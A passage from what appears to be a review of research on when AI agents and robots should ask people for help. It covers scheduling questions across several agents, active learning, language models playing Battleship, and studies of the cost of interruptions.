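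Some current systems don't allow any of this. Thea, the robot system that Wang and colleagues built, halts when it asks. It can also send the user a message without waiting, but this tool is meant for news, such as the start of a long action, not for questions. *Nexus* (2026) describes a platform on which a software agent can retrieve a user's history while a confirmation request is pending, although any action that needs the user's consent must wait. The paper also warns that cancelling a wait on one machine doesn't prove that an action has stopped on another. A designer who lets a system withdraw its questions would therefore have to check that a withdrawn question disappears from the owner's phone.

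### Several agents and one person

Suppose a manager has several purchasing agents, each missing a specification that may be in old orders. The manager can answer only one question per period, so every answer makes the other agents wait. The obvious solution is for the manager to give each question a priority score, based on how urgent the task is and how likely a search is to succeed, and answer the highest first.

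Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no such score is always optimal. In their counterexample the manager is always available, one search settles whether the records contain the answer, and no agent has other work. A search costs 0.01, and notifying and answering cost 0.05 each. Agent A's task is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and its search will probably succeed (p = 0.75). Agent B's delay cost is 1 and its search will probably fail (p = 0.10). Agent C's delay cost is 0.5 and only the manager can help it (p = 0). The expected total costs are:

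| The manager first answers | Only A and B are waiting | A, B and C are waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B | 6.135 | 7.360 |
| C | – | 7.860 |
| Nobody | 7.260 | 8.935 |

With only agents A and B, the manager should answer A while B searches. B's search will probably fail, so B will need an answer in the next period, but delaying B does little harm. When C joins, answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. It's then better to answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C. No score calculated from each task alone can give the right order in both cases, because adding C reverses the priority of A and B.

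Such reversals are rare, though. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of cases and changed whom the manager should answer first in 0.8%. An imperfect ranking can also work well. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) studied simulated delivery robots that sometimes get stuck and need an operator. They scored each robot separately, roughly by the highest price worth paying for an operator's time to help it. In cases small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and two operators, sending operators to the robots with the highest scores kept costs to at most 1.13 times the minimum.

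Finding the exact optimum takes too long with many agents, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang, Liu and Wang instead find exact solutions only for single tasks and pairs of tasks. The extra cost of sharing is the cost of a pair that shares one person minus the cost if each task had its own person. For example, if the manager is available half the time and two agents with delay costs of 4 and 1 can only wait for answers, the less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. Their Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding the single-task costs and the extra costs for all pairs. In each period it picks the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

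In 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks, the method's cost averaged 0.07% above the exact optimum and was at most 1.87% above it. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than asking in random order, and 29% lower than having each agent finish its other work, search once and then ask.

Most of that advantage doesn't come from coordination. A policy that plans each task well but ignores the others was only 1.24% above the optimum on average, although its worst case was 21%. It searches too little because it leaves out what a successful search saves the agents further back in the queue. This matters more as the queue grows. In larger simulated cases, the pairwise policy's saving over this one rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. A person with three or four agents could do nearly as well without coordinating them, if each agent follows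 sensible cut-offs.

Wang, Liu and Wang also ran the policies with real language-model agents, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had to choose from four suppliers the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit the user hadn't stated. A search returned six documents, most of them decoys such as old revisions and drafts. A script played the user. The agents recognised all 91 packets that contained the limit and rejected all 276 that didn't.

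When the user was always available and searches had a high cost, the pairwise policy had the same cost as always asking. It helped most when the user was available a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5. A search had a 0.24 chance of success and would save the agent that ran it 4.5, so its expected benefit to that agent was only 1.08, less than its cost. Agents therefore never searched under the policy that ignored the other agents. Under the pairwise policy, the four agents together ran 3.6 searches on average and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0, and costs were 11.2% lower. With only ten sets of tasks per setting, that saving varied widely (standard deviation 27.2%), but the expected saving under the model is 9.4%. The case study shows that the policy works when agents can read the evidence reliably, but provides little information about what happens when they can't.

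### What the model takes for granted

**The model treats every answer and every successful search as correct.** But the guest at the kitchen table may misremember when the food went in. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011), an earlier paper, models a robot that can ask people in nearby offices when it isn't sure where it is. Those people may be out or wrong, so the best route depends on who is likely to be in and how reliable they are. A longer route past a dependable helper can be better than a short one. This earlier model also assumes that asking the same person again produces the same answer, so the robot can't average away a person's errors as it can a sensor's.

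Their model doesn't penalize the robot for a question that gets no reply, on the grounds that a person who doesn't respond wasn't bothered. Wang, Liu and Wang penalize every notification, which is the safer assumption for phone messages because people can notice a message, lose their train of thought and still not answer.

**The model's agents never guess.** They must find the missing fact or get it from the person, even if they're already 99% sure of it. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) allows guessing in a simpler setting, where a robot that has failed at something can either try the repair it thinks is right or ask first. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected cost is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking, so it should ask if p is below about 59% and act if p is higher. Letting the model's agents guess would probably reduce both searches and questions,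 at least when mistakes are easy to undo.

**The agents know all the probabilities.** Wang, Liu and Wang tested how much this assumption matters by giving the policy wrong inputs in 144 cases. Halving p, lowering α by a quarter or shifting a by 0.2 raised the average gap from the optimum from 0.10% to at most 0.74%. The worst case was 10.3% above the optimum and occurred when the input for how often the person was available was too low. With that error, the policy that ignores the other agents did better on average.

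An agent could learn the probabilities as it works. Rosenthal and colleagues' simulated robot began by assuming that two helpers were never available. After 5,000 runs, it estimated their availability at 67% and 41%; the true figures were 70% and 40%. A household robot that asks a few questions a day would need years to collect that much experience. The simulated robot can also attribute a missing answer to the wrong person, because it asks for help when it doesn't know which office it has reached.

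The model also treats the person's availability in each period as independent of the last. People tend to answer several messages in one sitting and then become unavailable. Wang, Liu and Wang acknowledge this and suggest that, in that case, agents should have their questions ready when a session begins.

**One controller runs everything.** It tracks the state of every task, decides which agent searches and picks the question that the person answers. A company could build this for its own agents. It's harder to imagine in a home where the robot, the phone assistant and the shopping agent come from different firms, each with a reason to describe its own task as urgent. The person would also have to answer questions in the controller's order, but many people will answer whatever is easiest or most interesting.

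### How many robots one person can supervise

Robotics researchers studied shared attention long before language-model agents, usually by asking how many robots one operator can handle. Olsen and Wood (2004) proposed in *Fan-out* estimating this number by dividing the time a robot works usefully after a command by the time the operator spends on it. If a robot works for 60 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can run six. A car needs almost constant steering, so one person can drive only one at a time.

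The simple ratio tends to overestimate how many robots one person can handle. Olsen and Wood point out that the time each robot needs includes the time the operator takes to notice which one is in trouble and remember what it was doing, and that both take longer as the fleet grows. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to a simulation of drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, the predicted number per operator fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the drones were highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

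*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common versions of the formula still overestimate how many robots one operator can supervise. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator *believes* it can, since an operator who misjudges a robot's abilities will supervise fewer robots than those abilities allow. Researchers still use the original ratio for planning. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests an interface for supervising drones, estimated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds and used the ratio to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

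Robots may also have to wait for help even when the operator's average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from trials with a single robot, that ten robots learning to handle objects would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. If calls for help came at random, a robot on the most demanding task would find the operator busy with another robot about a quarter of the time. Scheduling can shorten these waits when the operator knows in advance how long every task takes, with and without help. But Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) proved in *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* that, even with this information, finding the schedule that finishes soonest is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

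## Active learning and preference elicitation: choosing the question

A robot that has decided to ask still has to choose a question. Machine-learning researchers have studied this choice for decades in a field called active learning. In ordinary supervised learning, a person picks examples and labels them, for instance by marking photographs of food "keep" or "throw away". In active learning, the program picks the examples for the person to label, and it should need fewer labels if it chooses well.

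The simplest method is uncertainty sampling, in which the program asks about the example whose label it is least sure of. If a robot estimates a 0.97 probability that the owner no longer wants the milk, 0.9 for the cheese and 0.6 for the rice, it asks about the rice.

### Measuring a question in bits

Expected information gain is how much an answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about whatever it is trying to learn. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which comes in bits. An agent with n equally likely possibilities in mind has an entropy of log₂ n bits. The expected information gain of a question q is

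EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(y) · H(b_y)

Here b and b_y are the agent's beliefs before and after the answer y, as in the formula for the value of information.

Suppose the owner asks the robot to bring her lunch, which is in one of eight identical containers, four on each of two shelves. The robot's uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it asks "Is it on the top shelf?", either answer leaves four containers, or 2 bits, so the question removes 1 bit. If it asks "Is it the one at the front left?", a yes leaves no uncertainty, but a no, which has a probability of 7/8, leaves seven containers, or 2.81 bits, so the question removes only 0.54 bits on average. Three questions that each halve the possibilities are always enough to find the lunch, while asking about one container at a time takes 4.4 questions on average and can take seven.

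People also make mistakes. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, a study of people and language models playing Battleship, give a formula for a yes-or-no question to someone who answers wrongly with probability ε:

EIG(q) = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

Here p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is yes with probability x. The first term measures how unpredictable the reply is, and the second measures how much of that unpredictability comes from the person's mistakes. If the owner is wrong one time in ten, the shelf question provides 0.53 bits of information on average, and the front-left question provides 0.25.

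### People who don't answer, or answer wrongly

Donmez and Carbonell (2008) point out in *Proactive learning* that early work on active learning mostly assumed a single source of labels that is never wrong, always answers, and charges nothing or the same for every question. Their approach, proactive learning, drops all four assumptions, so the learner has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask.

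Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, restate the problem formally and score each pairing of a question with a person:

score = P(answers) × P(answer is right) × value of the label / cost

Suppose a robot would gain 1 bit from a perfect answer to a yes-or-no question. The owner upstairs replies to half of the robot's messages and is right 98% of the time, and the penalty for asking her is 1. The guest at the table replies 90% of the time and is right 70% of the time, and the penalty for asking him is 0.5. Multiplying the 1 bit by each person's reply rate and accuracy, then dividing by the penalty, gives the owner 0.49 and the guest 1.26, so the robot should apparently ask the guest.

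That is a mistake, because the score gives half credit for answering by coin toss. An answer that is right 70% of the time carries 0.12 bits, and one that is right 98% of the time carries 0.86. The owner provides 0.43 bits per unit of cost and the guest 0.21. A robot that uses the simpler score will therefore tend to ask whoever is nearby and talkative.

The learner also needs to know how reliable each person is. Sometimes a contract specifies this, as when a laboratory guarantees its accuracy. Otherwise, Wray and Zilberstein spend part of the budget on questions about typical examples. They assume that someone who ignores one question will probably ignore similar ones, and they admit that this is a strong assumption. Their method plans the whole series of requests in advance. It matched or beat the 2008 algorithms in five scenarios, each on two datasets.

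### Questions people can answer

Some preferences are hard to state or demonstrate. Few people could say in numbers how close a robot's arm may pass to a wine glass, or guide a many-jointed arm through the movement themselves. In preference elicitation by comparison, the system instead shows the person two behaviours and asks which is better. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used such choices to learn a reward function, a formula that scores how good a behaviour is.

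The formula typically adds up features such as speed and distance from obstacles, each multiplied by a weight, so the robot has to learn the weights. Each choice the person makes lowers the probability of weights that would have predicted the opposite choice. Sadigh and colleagues' system constructs each pair of behaviours so that the person's choice eliminates as much as possible of the remaining space of weights, a method called volume removal. In simulated driving, it learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or couldn't construct new ones.

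*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that the best possible question by volume removal's measure is a choice between two identical behaviours. With two options, the measure is 2p(1 − p), where p is the robot's probability that the person will pick the first. It is highest when the robot can't predict the answer, even if that's because the person can't tell the options apart. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the best pair usually got stuck on some other pair.

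Even when the options differ, they may be too close for a person to judge. In the paper's example, a robot that knows only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

Information gain avoids this because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the robot's uncertainty about the answer. For two identical behaviours, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the robot has no idea which behaviour the person will choose but the person is sure, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. So the robot doesn't need a separate rule for asking easy questions, provided it has a good model of how people choose.

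Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain and volume removal on four simulated tasks. Simulated users gave 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers on average with information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. Adding an "about equal" option cut the information-gain range to 1.1 to 1.7. The researchers then asked real people 15 questions from each method in random order. Fifteen people watched simulations and 12 watched a robot arm. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two tasks where they compared the robot's learned behaviours, they also preferred those learned from the information-gain questions.

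This work models people as more likely to make errors when the two options are closer in value. But a pair can also be hard to judge for other reasons, such as when the behaviours differ in six ways at once. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add a penalty that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature.

### What people think of a robot that keeps asking

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise pictures made of two paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of any square. Simon kept track of every rule that fitted the labels so far and asked about arrangements on which those rules disagreed most.

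Each person taught Simon in four ways. In the first, Simon never asked a question. In the second, it asked after every label. In the third, it asked only when the last label had taught it nothing new or when few informative arrangements were left. In the fourth, it asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

When Simon asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught it exactly the right rule. All three ways of asking did significantly better, and they didn't differ significantly from one another, so constant questions had no clear advantage over occasional ones. People rated constant questions the easiest way to teach, and one explained, "I didn't have to think". Others felt bombarded, or felt they no longer had much of a part in the teaching. When people had to choose between the two modes with fewer questions, two-thirds preferred the one where Simon asked only when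 invited.

The researchers expected people to ignore more questions when Simon asked all the time, but people answered a larger share of them. Simon could ask for only one of the two shapes to change at a time, so some questions taught it nothing and only led to a later question. These made up a larger share of the questions in the modes where Simon asked less often, and people often noticed them and declined to answer. In a short session, pointless questions may discourage people from answering more than frequent questions do.

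Simon's questions also affected when people stopped teaching. People overestimated what Simon had learned when it asked no questions. When it did ask, they underestimated what it had learned and kept teaching after it had finished learning, so the questions saved no significant time.

Some of these differences may have other causes, because the session without questions always came first and each mode used a different picture. The teachers also had nothing else to do, and someone cooking dinner would probably tire of the questions sooner.

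Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, turned to what a robot should ask when it is learning a movement. They first showed 12 people videos of unfamiliar tasks and invited questions. Of the questions people asked, 82% were about a feature of the task, such as whether the colour of a piece mattered. Another 14% asked whether an action was right, and only 4% asked for a demonstration. Simon then put all three kinds of question to 18 people who were teaching it to pour or sprinkle:

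| Kind of question | Example | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | Ranked smartest by | Ranked easiest by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Simon pours, then asks whether that was right | 14.1 | 3.3 | 3 people | 10 people |
| Demonstration | Simon moves to a starting position and asks the person to show it the rest | 7.4 | 24.1 | 2 people | 3 people |
| Feature | Simon asks whether it can pour from different heights | 9.6 | 7.2 | 13 people | 5 people |

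The rankings for ease could be due to chance, but the rankings for smartness probably aren't. The feature questions took longer to answer mainly because a few people misunderstood them. Without those cases, the average was 4.1 seconds. The researchers scripted Simon's questions and tied each kind to a single skill, so the results don't show that a robot could come up with good feature questions on its own.

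Yes-or-no questions can also lose useful information. One person said yes to Simon, then wrote in the questionnaire that the method would work only with a full box of cereal.

### Ask or shoot

A robot like Simon could ask only the kinds of question its designers had prepared, but a language model can draft a question about almost anything. Recent systems combine this ability with the older calculations. REVOIR, the 2026 system described earlier, has a model draft several questions and then estimates the value of each. Grand and colleagues took a similar approach using information gain, in a game where the player must also decide when to stop asking and act.

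In this version of Battleship, one player, the Captain, hunts for four ships, each two to five squares long, on an 8 × 8 grid. On each turn the Captain either fires at a square or asks a question. A second player, the Spotter, sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, so asking questions doesn't lower it.

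Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, earning 20 cents for each hit and losing 10 for each miss. Captains asked 8.2 questions per game on average and scored 0.615. Pairs that asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, though this could be partly because keener players do both. Players were also told that their bonus depended on asking thoughtful questions, so the game is weak evidence of how often people would ask without that incentive.

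Human Spotters answered 92.5% of questions correctly. When fifteen language models answered directly, their accuracy ranged from about chance to 92.8%. Having the models reason and then write a short program to work out each answer raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average. The models had more trouble with questions that relied on earlier moves or conversation, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" GPT-4o got 72.8% of self-contained questions right but 60.4% of the others, while people did almost equally well on both.

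Three models then played Captain for 54 games each, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The researchers also tested three additions, all of which use a program that generates many possible boards and weights them by how well they fit the shots and answers so far:

- For better questions, the model drafts up to ten. The program works out the answer to each on every sampled board and picks the question with the highest expected information gain.
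- For better shots, the program fires at the square most likely to contain a ship.
- To decide between the two, the program compares the best shot now with the best shot it expects to have after an answer. It asks if the later shot is more likely to hit, even after a 5% discount for the delay.

| Captain | F1 score | Shots | Questions | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 28.3 | 8.2 | 0.35 |
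| Program that takes the likeliest shot and never asks | 0.614 | 28.8 | 0 | – |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 0.367 | 30.4 | 14.9 | 0.24 |
| with better questions | 0.393 | 29.4 | 14.8 | 0.47 |
| with better shots | 0.685 | 24.9 | 14.3 | 0.27 |
| with both | 0.741 | 21.7 | 13.9 | 0.48 |
| with all three additions | 0.764 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.450 | 36.6 | 14.1 | 0.30 |
| with all three additions | 0.782 | 20.1 | 15.0 | 0.51 |
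| GPT-5 alone | 0.716 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 0.47 |
| with better questions and shots | 0.722 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 0.50 |

Asking better questions nearly doubled the information Llama-4-Scout got from each answer, bringing it close to the maximum of 0.53 bits. The share of its questions that could yield no information fell from 18.5% to 0.2%, but its score barely rose. Choosing better shots raised the score far more, even though the questions stayed almost as poor as before, because the model had been getting useful answers and failing to act on them. Once it could use those answers, asking better questions added another 0.056 to the score.

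The program that asked no questions did as well as people who asked eight. So a designer whose agent asks too much should first check whether it makes good use of the information it already has.

With all three additions, Llama-4-Scout beat people in 82% of comparisons on the same board and beat GPT-5 in 67%. Its 54 games cost $1.44, compared with $143.83 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 gained almost nothing from better questions and shots, and today's stronger models probably need this help even less in a game this simple.

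The rule for choosing between asking and shooting made the models ask more questions. Llama-4-Scout went from 13.9 to 15.0 and GPT-4o from 11.6 to 15.0, nearly the whole allowance, although the rule also spread the questions more evenly over the game. Asking more makes sense when questions carry no penalty, but it would make less sense if they did. GPT-4o with all three additions asked seven more questions than GPT-5 alone and took 2.8 fewer shots, so GPT-5 would be the better player if each question counted as more than about 0.4 of a shot.

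Grand and colleagues got similar gains in a version of *Guess Who?* with 100 characters, eight questions and a single guess. Llama-4-Scout's success rate rose from 30% to 72%, and GPT-4o's rose from 62% to 90%. Every player used all eight questions.

The method would be harder to use in a kitchen. A short program can generate possible Battleship boards, but nobody has an equally reliable way to generate everything an owner might want. The calculation also assumes the same 10% error rate for every question, so it treats a question about five scattered squares as no harder than one about a whole row. GPT-5 can probably answer either, but a person might get the first one wrong. Bıyık and colleagues tried to account for this difficulty.

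### Bits are not usefulness

Information gain treats every bit as equally valuable. In the earlier fridge example, when the owner was equally likely to want or not want the food, her answer provided 1 bit and reduced the expected loss by 1.00. When the robot was 85% sure that she didn't want the food, her answer provided only 0.61 bits but reduced the expected loss by 1.70. A robot with time to ask about only one of these containers should choose the second, but a robot choosing by information gain would ask about the first. Asking whether mouldy food is curry or stew could also provide up to 1 bit, even though the answer wouldn't affect whether to throw the food away.

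Choosing questions by expected information gain, measured in bits, works better when the robot can't foresee how it will use the answer. A robot learning someone's tastes for years of future chores has good reason to reduce its uncertainty generally. For a single decision, it should calculate how each question's answer would affect that decision, if it can.

Most of these studies also fix the number of questions in advance. Simon asked two questions about each movement, and Wray and Zilberstein's algorithm keeps issuing queries until the money or examples run out. These experiments can show which question is best, but not whether the robot should have asked one at all.

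Bıyık and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop asking. The robot subtracts a penalty from the information gain of each possible question and stops when even the best result is negative. They prove that looking further ahead wouldn't change this decision, because in their model a question never becomes more informative after other answers. But an answer can become more useful after other answers, as with the two flatmates whose answers were worthless separately but valuable together. The rule also requires someone to decide how many bits of information a minute of the owner's time is worth, and no single figure would suit both a question about whether she wants the food and one about whether it's curry or stew.

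## Experiments on people who are interrupted or asked for help

So far, the penalty for asking a question has been a number somebody chose. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure it by interrupting people and recording the effects on their work and mood. Others have measured how often people agree to help, which matters just as much to an agent that depends on a reply.

### Lost time and stress

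Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a human-resources manager who returns from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of 12 emails. During two of them, a "supervisor" in another room phoned or messaged every two minutes with a question that needed an immediate answer. The questions were about human resources, like the emails, in one batch and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 employees.

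| Average per person | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, excluding the interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished the emails about 10% faster when the supervisor kept interrupting, and they made no more mistakes. They wrote slightly less, and the researchers think they also worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. But they felt more stressed and frustrated after only about 20 minutes. A designer who measured only output would miss this and wrongly conclude that questions do no harm beyond the time taken to answer them.

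Questions about human resources were no less disruptive than questions about hot dogs. So an agent shouldn't assume that a question will barely disrupt someone just because it's about their current task. But none of the supervisor's questions helped with the emails, and people may mind less when answering improves their own work.

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, found much larger delays in real offices. They logged the computer activity of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. Email alerts arrived about four times an hour and instant-message alerts about three times. People switched to the alerting program within 15 seconds for 41% of the email alerts and 71% of the message alerts. They took an average of 9.5 minutes after an email alert and 8 minutes after a message alert to reopen anything they had been working on. When they had switched immediately,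 they took another 16.5 minutes to resume the work after an email alert and 11 minutes after a message alert.

The 16.5-minute average has a standard deviation of 27 minutes, so a minority of very long absences probably account for much of it. The study also had no comparison group without alerts, and everyone the researchers interviewed said they habitually checked email unprompted, so some of the absences would have happened anyway.

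The office workers' results probably differ from those of the email experiment because the office workers had other things they could do. Mark and colleagues' volunteers had one task and were told to hurry, while the office workers went to read one email and found others. While away from their main task, the office workers opened messages at about seven times their usual rate. They also returned sooner to windows that stayed mostly visible than to windows covered by other programs. An agent could therefore avoid some of the delay by asking where the person is already working instead of sending the question to an inbox.

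### Asking at a natural break

People try to reach a stopping point before they switch tasks. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people who switched immediately after an email alert completed paragraphs at a rate of 12.8 a minute between the alert and the switch, compared with 0.78 normally. That interval lasted only about two seconds, so the higher rate mostly means that people quickly finished the line and pressed the return key.

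Experiments on timing suggest that a question does less harm between tasks, when a person has less to keep in mind. Iqbal and Horvitz cite earlier work by Iqbal and Bailey, in which people interrupted during mentally demanding stretches took longer to resume and felt worse. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that an instant message early in a search was more likely than a late one to make people forget what they were searching for.

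*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* found a similar pattern among programmers using an assistant that made unprompted suggestions. The assistant intervened 229 times. Programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at boundaries in their work, such as just after committing a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, such as after they declined an edit. Someone who has just declined an edit may be unimpressed with the assistant rather than busy, so timing might not explain the whole difference. These were also offers of help, which people can ignore with little loss. An agent that needs an answer to continue has more reason to interrupt.

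### Estimating whether someone is free

A coding assistant can detect a commit, but a robot in a doorway has to judge whether the person inside is busy. *Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility and a Study of Its Effects* (Banerjee, Silva and Chernova, 2018) defines interruptibility as a person's receptiveness to interruption at a given moment, and reviews several ways to estimate it. Some systems use a detailed model of the person's task, which requires knowing the task and watching the person constantly. Others use a room's past occupancy, or treat an open office door as a sign that the person can be interrupted. Still others use social cues such as gaze and posture. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) suggests also using calendar events, walking speed and time of day. A calendar shows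 only when someone planned to be busy, so it works best alongside a way to observe what the person is doing now.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate how interruptible a person is from laser, video and sound data and from the objects around the person. Someone holding a coffee mug in a lounge, for example, is probably easier to interrupt than someone there with a laptop. Their scale has four levels: free and aware of the robot, free but unaware of it, busy but interruptible if necessary, and too busy to interrupt. A separate rating covers cases where the robot can't tell. Whether to ask also depends on urgency, because an urgent question can justify interrupting a busy person.

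Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, tested estimates of whether a person can be interrupted. Each of the 42 participants spent about 50 minutes in a mock factory, building wooden structures from instructions on a tablet. The experimenters paused the work twice, blaming invented technical faults. A robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own building task. It paused at the edge of the room before approaching, and after asking, it waited up to two minutes for the person to start. For a third of the participants, it approached at random times. For another third, it approached once a program had classified the person as interruptible for 2.5 seconds in a row. For the rest, a hidden human observer watched the robot's video and decided when it should approach.

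| Who or what chose the moment | Average wait if the person was busy | Average wait if the person was free | Requests made during a build | Median delay before help began, when the person was busy | Median rating for timing and consideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 17 s | 19 s | 41% | 48 s | 4 |
| Program | 46 s | 10 s | 32% | 21 s | 7 |
| Human observer | 176 s | 3 s | 4% | 12 s | 9 |

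Participants completed about as many tasks in total however the robot timed its requests. They protected their own work by making the robot wait or ignoring it, so bad timing mainly hurt the robot. The median participant ignored no requests when the observer chose the moment, one when the program chose it and 1.5 when it was random. *Exploring the cost of interruptions in human robot teaming (2023)* similarly reports that when a robot interrupted a teammate for information, the person's performance on a secondary task fell only slightly, but people rated the interrupting robot as significantly less helpful.

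The human observers' results are good evidence for timing questions well, but the program's results are less convincing. People rated the program's timing well above random timing, but its shorter delay could be due to luck (p = 0.08), and the number of ignored requests didn't differ significantly between the two. The program also had advantages it would lack in a new building, because the researchers trained it partly on recordings from the same experiment and trained it to recognise the participants' tablet. An earlier version was almost perfect on recordings from a kitchen, but its F1 score fell to 0.79 in this experiment's pilot trials. The improved version reached 0.87.

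Even people disagree about when to interrupt. One observer never sent the robot over during a build, while the other preferred to send it just as people were finishing. The observers also kept the robot waiting for almost three minutes when the person was busy. Banerjee and colleagues don't count this as wasted time because a robot could look for someone else to ask, though a robot that needs its owner's decision usually can't.

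### Whether people agree to help

Flynn and Lake (2008), in *If you need help, just ask*, found that people underestimate how likely others are to agree to a direct request for help, by as much as 50%. Their explanation was that the person asking tends to overlook how uncomfortable it is to say no.

Zhao and Epley (2022), in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, ran six experiments with 2,118 people and concluded, unlike Flynn and Lake, that people mainly underestimate how much others want to help. In one experiment, about 50 visitors to a botanical garden could have a free instant photograph if they asked a stranger to take it. All but four of the first strangers they approached agreed. The visitors had expected the strangers to feel less pleased and more inconvenienced than the strangers later reported. They had also overestimated how uncomfortable refusing would feel, at 6.7 out of 10 compared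 with the helpers' own 4.8, whereas Flynn and Lake's explanation predicts that they would underestimate it.

Zhao and Epley's evidence about discomfort varied across their other experiments, and in the garden only people who had helped filled in the helpers' survey. People who have just done a favour may also prefer to believe they enjoyed it. But the answers were anonymous, and the same gap in expected willingness appeared when people recalled real requests from their own lives.

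These findings may not apply to machines. The bias is in the person asking, and a robot doesn't feel awkward about approaching strangers. Its designer might, though, and so could set the penalty for asking a question too high. The error may go the other way for an agent that sends messages, since *Ask in Person* found that people making requests by email overestimated how many strangers would agree.

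Both explanations of why people say yes may apply less when a machine asks, because refusing a machine is probably less awkward than refusing a person, and helping one may be less satisfying. Zhao and Epley cite an observational study in eight cultures in which people fulfilled 88% of everyday requests. Nanavati and colleagues' robot received the help it asked for only 29% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable, because many everyday requests are small favours between people who know each other, while the robot's requests took time from strangers under pressure. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that a robot will get help as often as a visitor with a camera.

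### Busy people and repeated requests

Nanavati and colleagues had 140 people play an online game as an IT worker who walks around an office fixing computers under time pressure. A delivery robot that was new to the building sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Players ignored 45% of its 1,260 requests, clicked "Can't Help" for 21% and led the robot to the right room for 29%. For the rest, they agreed to help but didn't get the robot to its destination.

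The researchers fitted a formula to these choices:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

Here b is how busy the person is, measured as the minimum time needed to reach the next job divided by the time available. It is 0 during a break. The share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help is ρ. The person's own helpfulness is h, which is 0 for an average person and has a standard deviation of about 2.4. For an average person, the formula gives these probabilities:

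| How busy the person is | Robot asked in one of the last five encounters | Robot asked in all five |
|---|---|---|
| On a break (b = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough time to help and finish the job (b = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| Barely enough time for the job alone (b = 1/3) | 7% | 0.8% |

Past requests make no difference during a break, because b is 0 and the last term drops out. They matter more the busier the person is. Asking every time instead of one time in five cuts the odds of help by 63% in the middle row and by 90% in the bottom row. The formula smooths the data, since the actual rate of helping didn't fall steadily as requests became more frequent.

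Differences between people matter even more. If the robot has asked every time and the person has just enough time to help, someone one standard deviation above average in helpfulness agrees 58% of the time, compared with 1% for someone one standard deviation below. A robot therefore gains a lot by learning who tends to help. But the formula leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. It predicted 78% of responses correctly on new data, while always predicting that the person wouldn't help was right 69% of the time.

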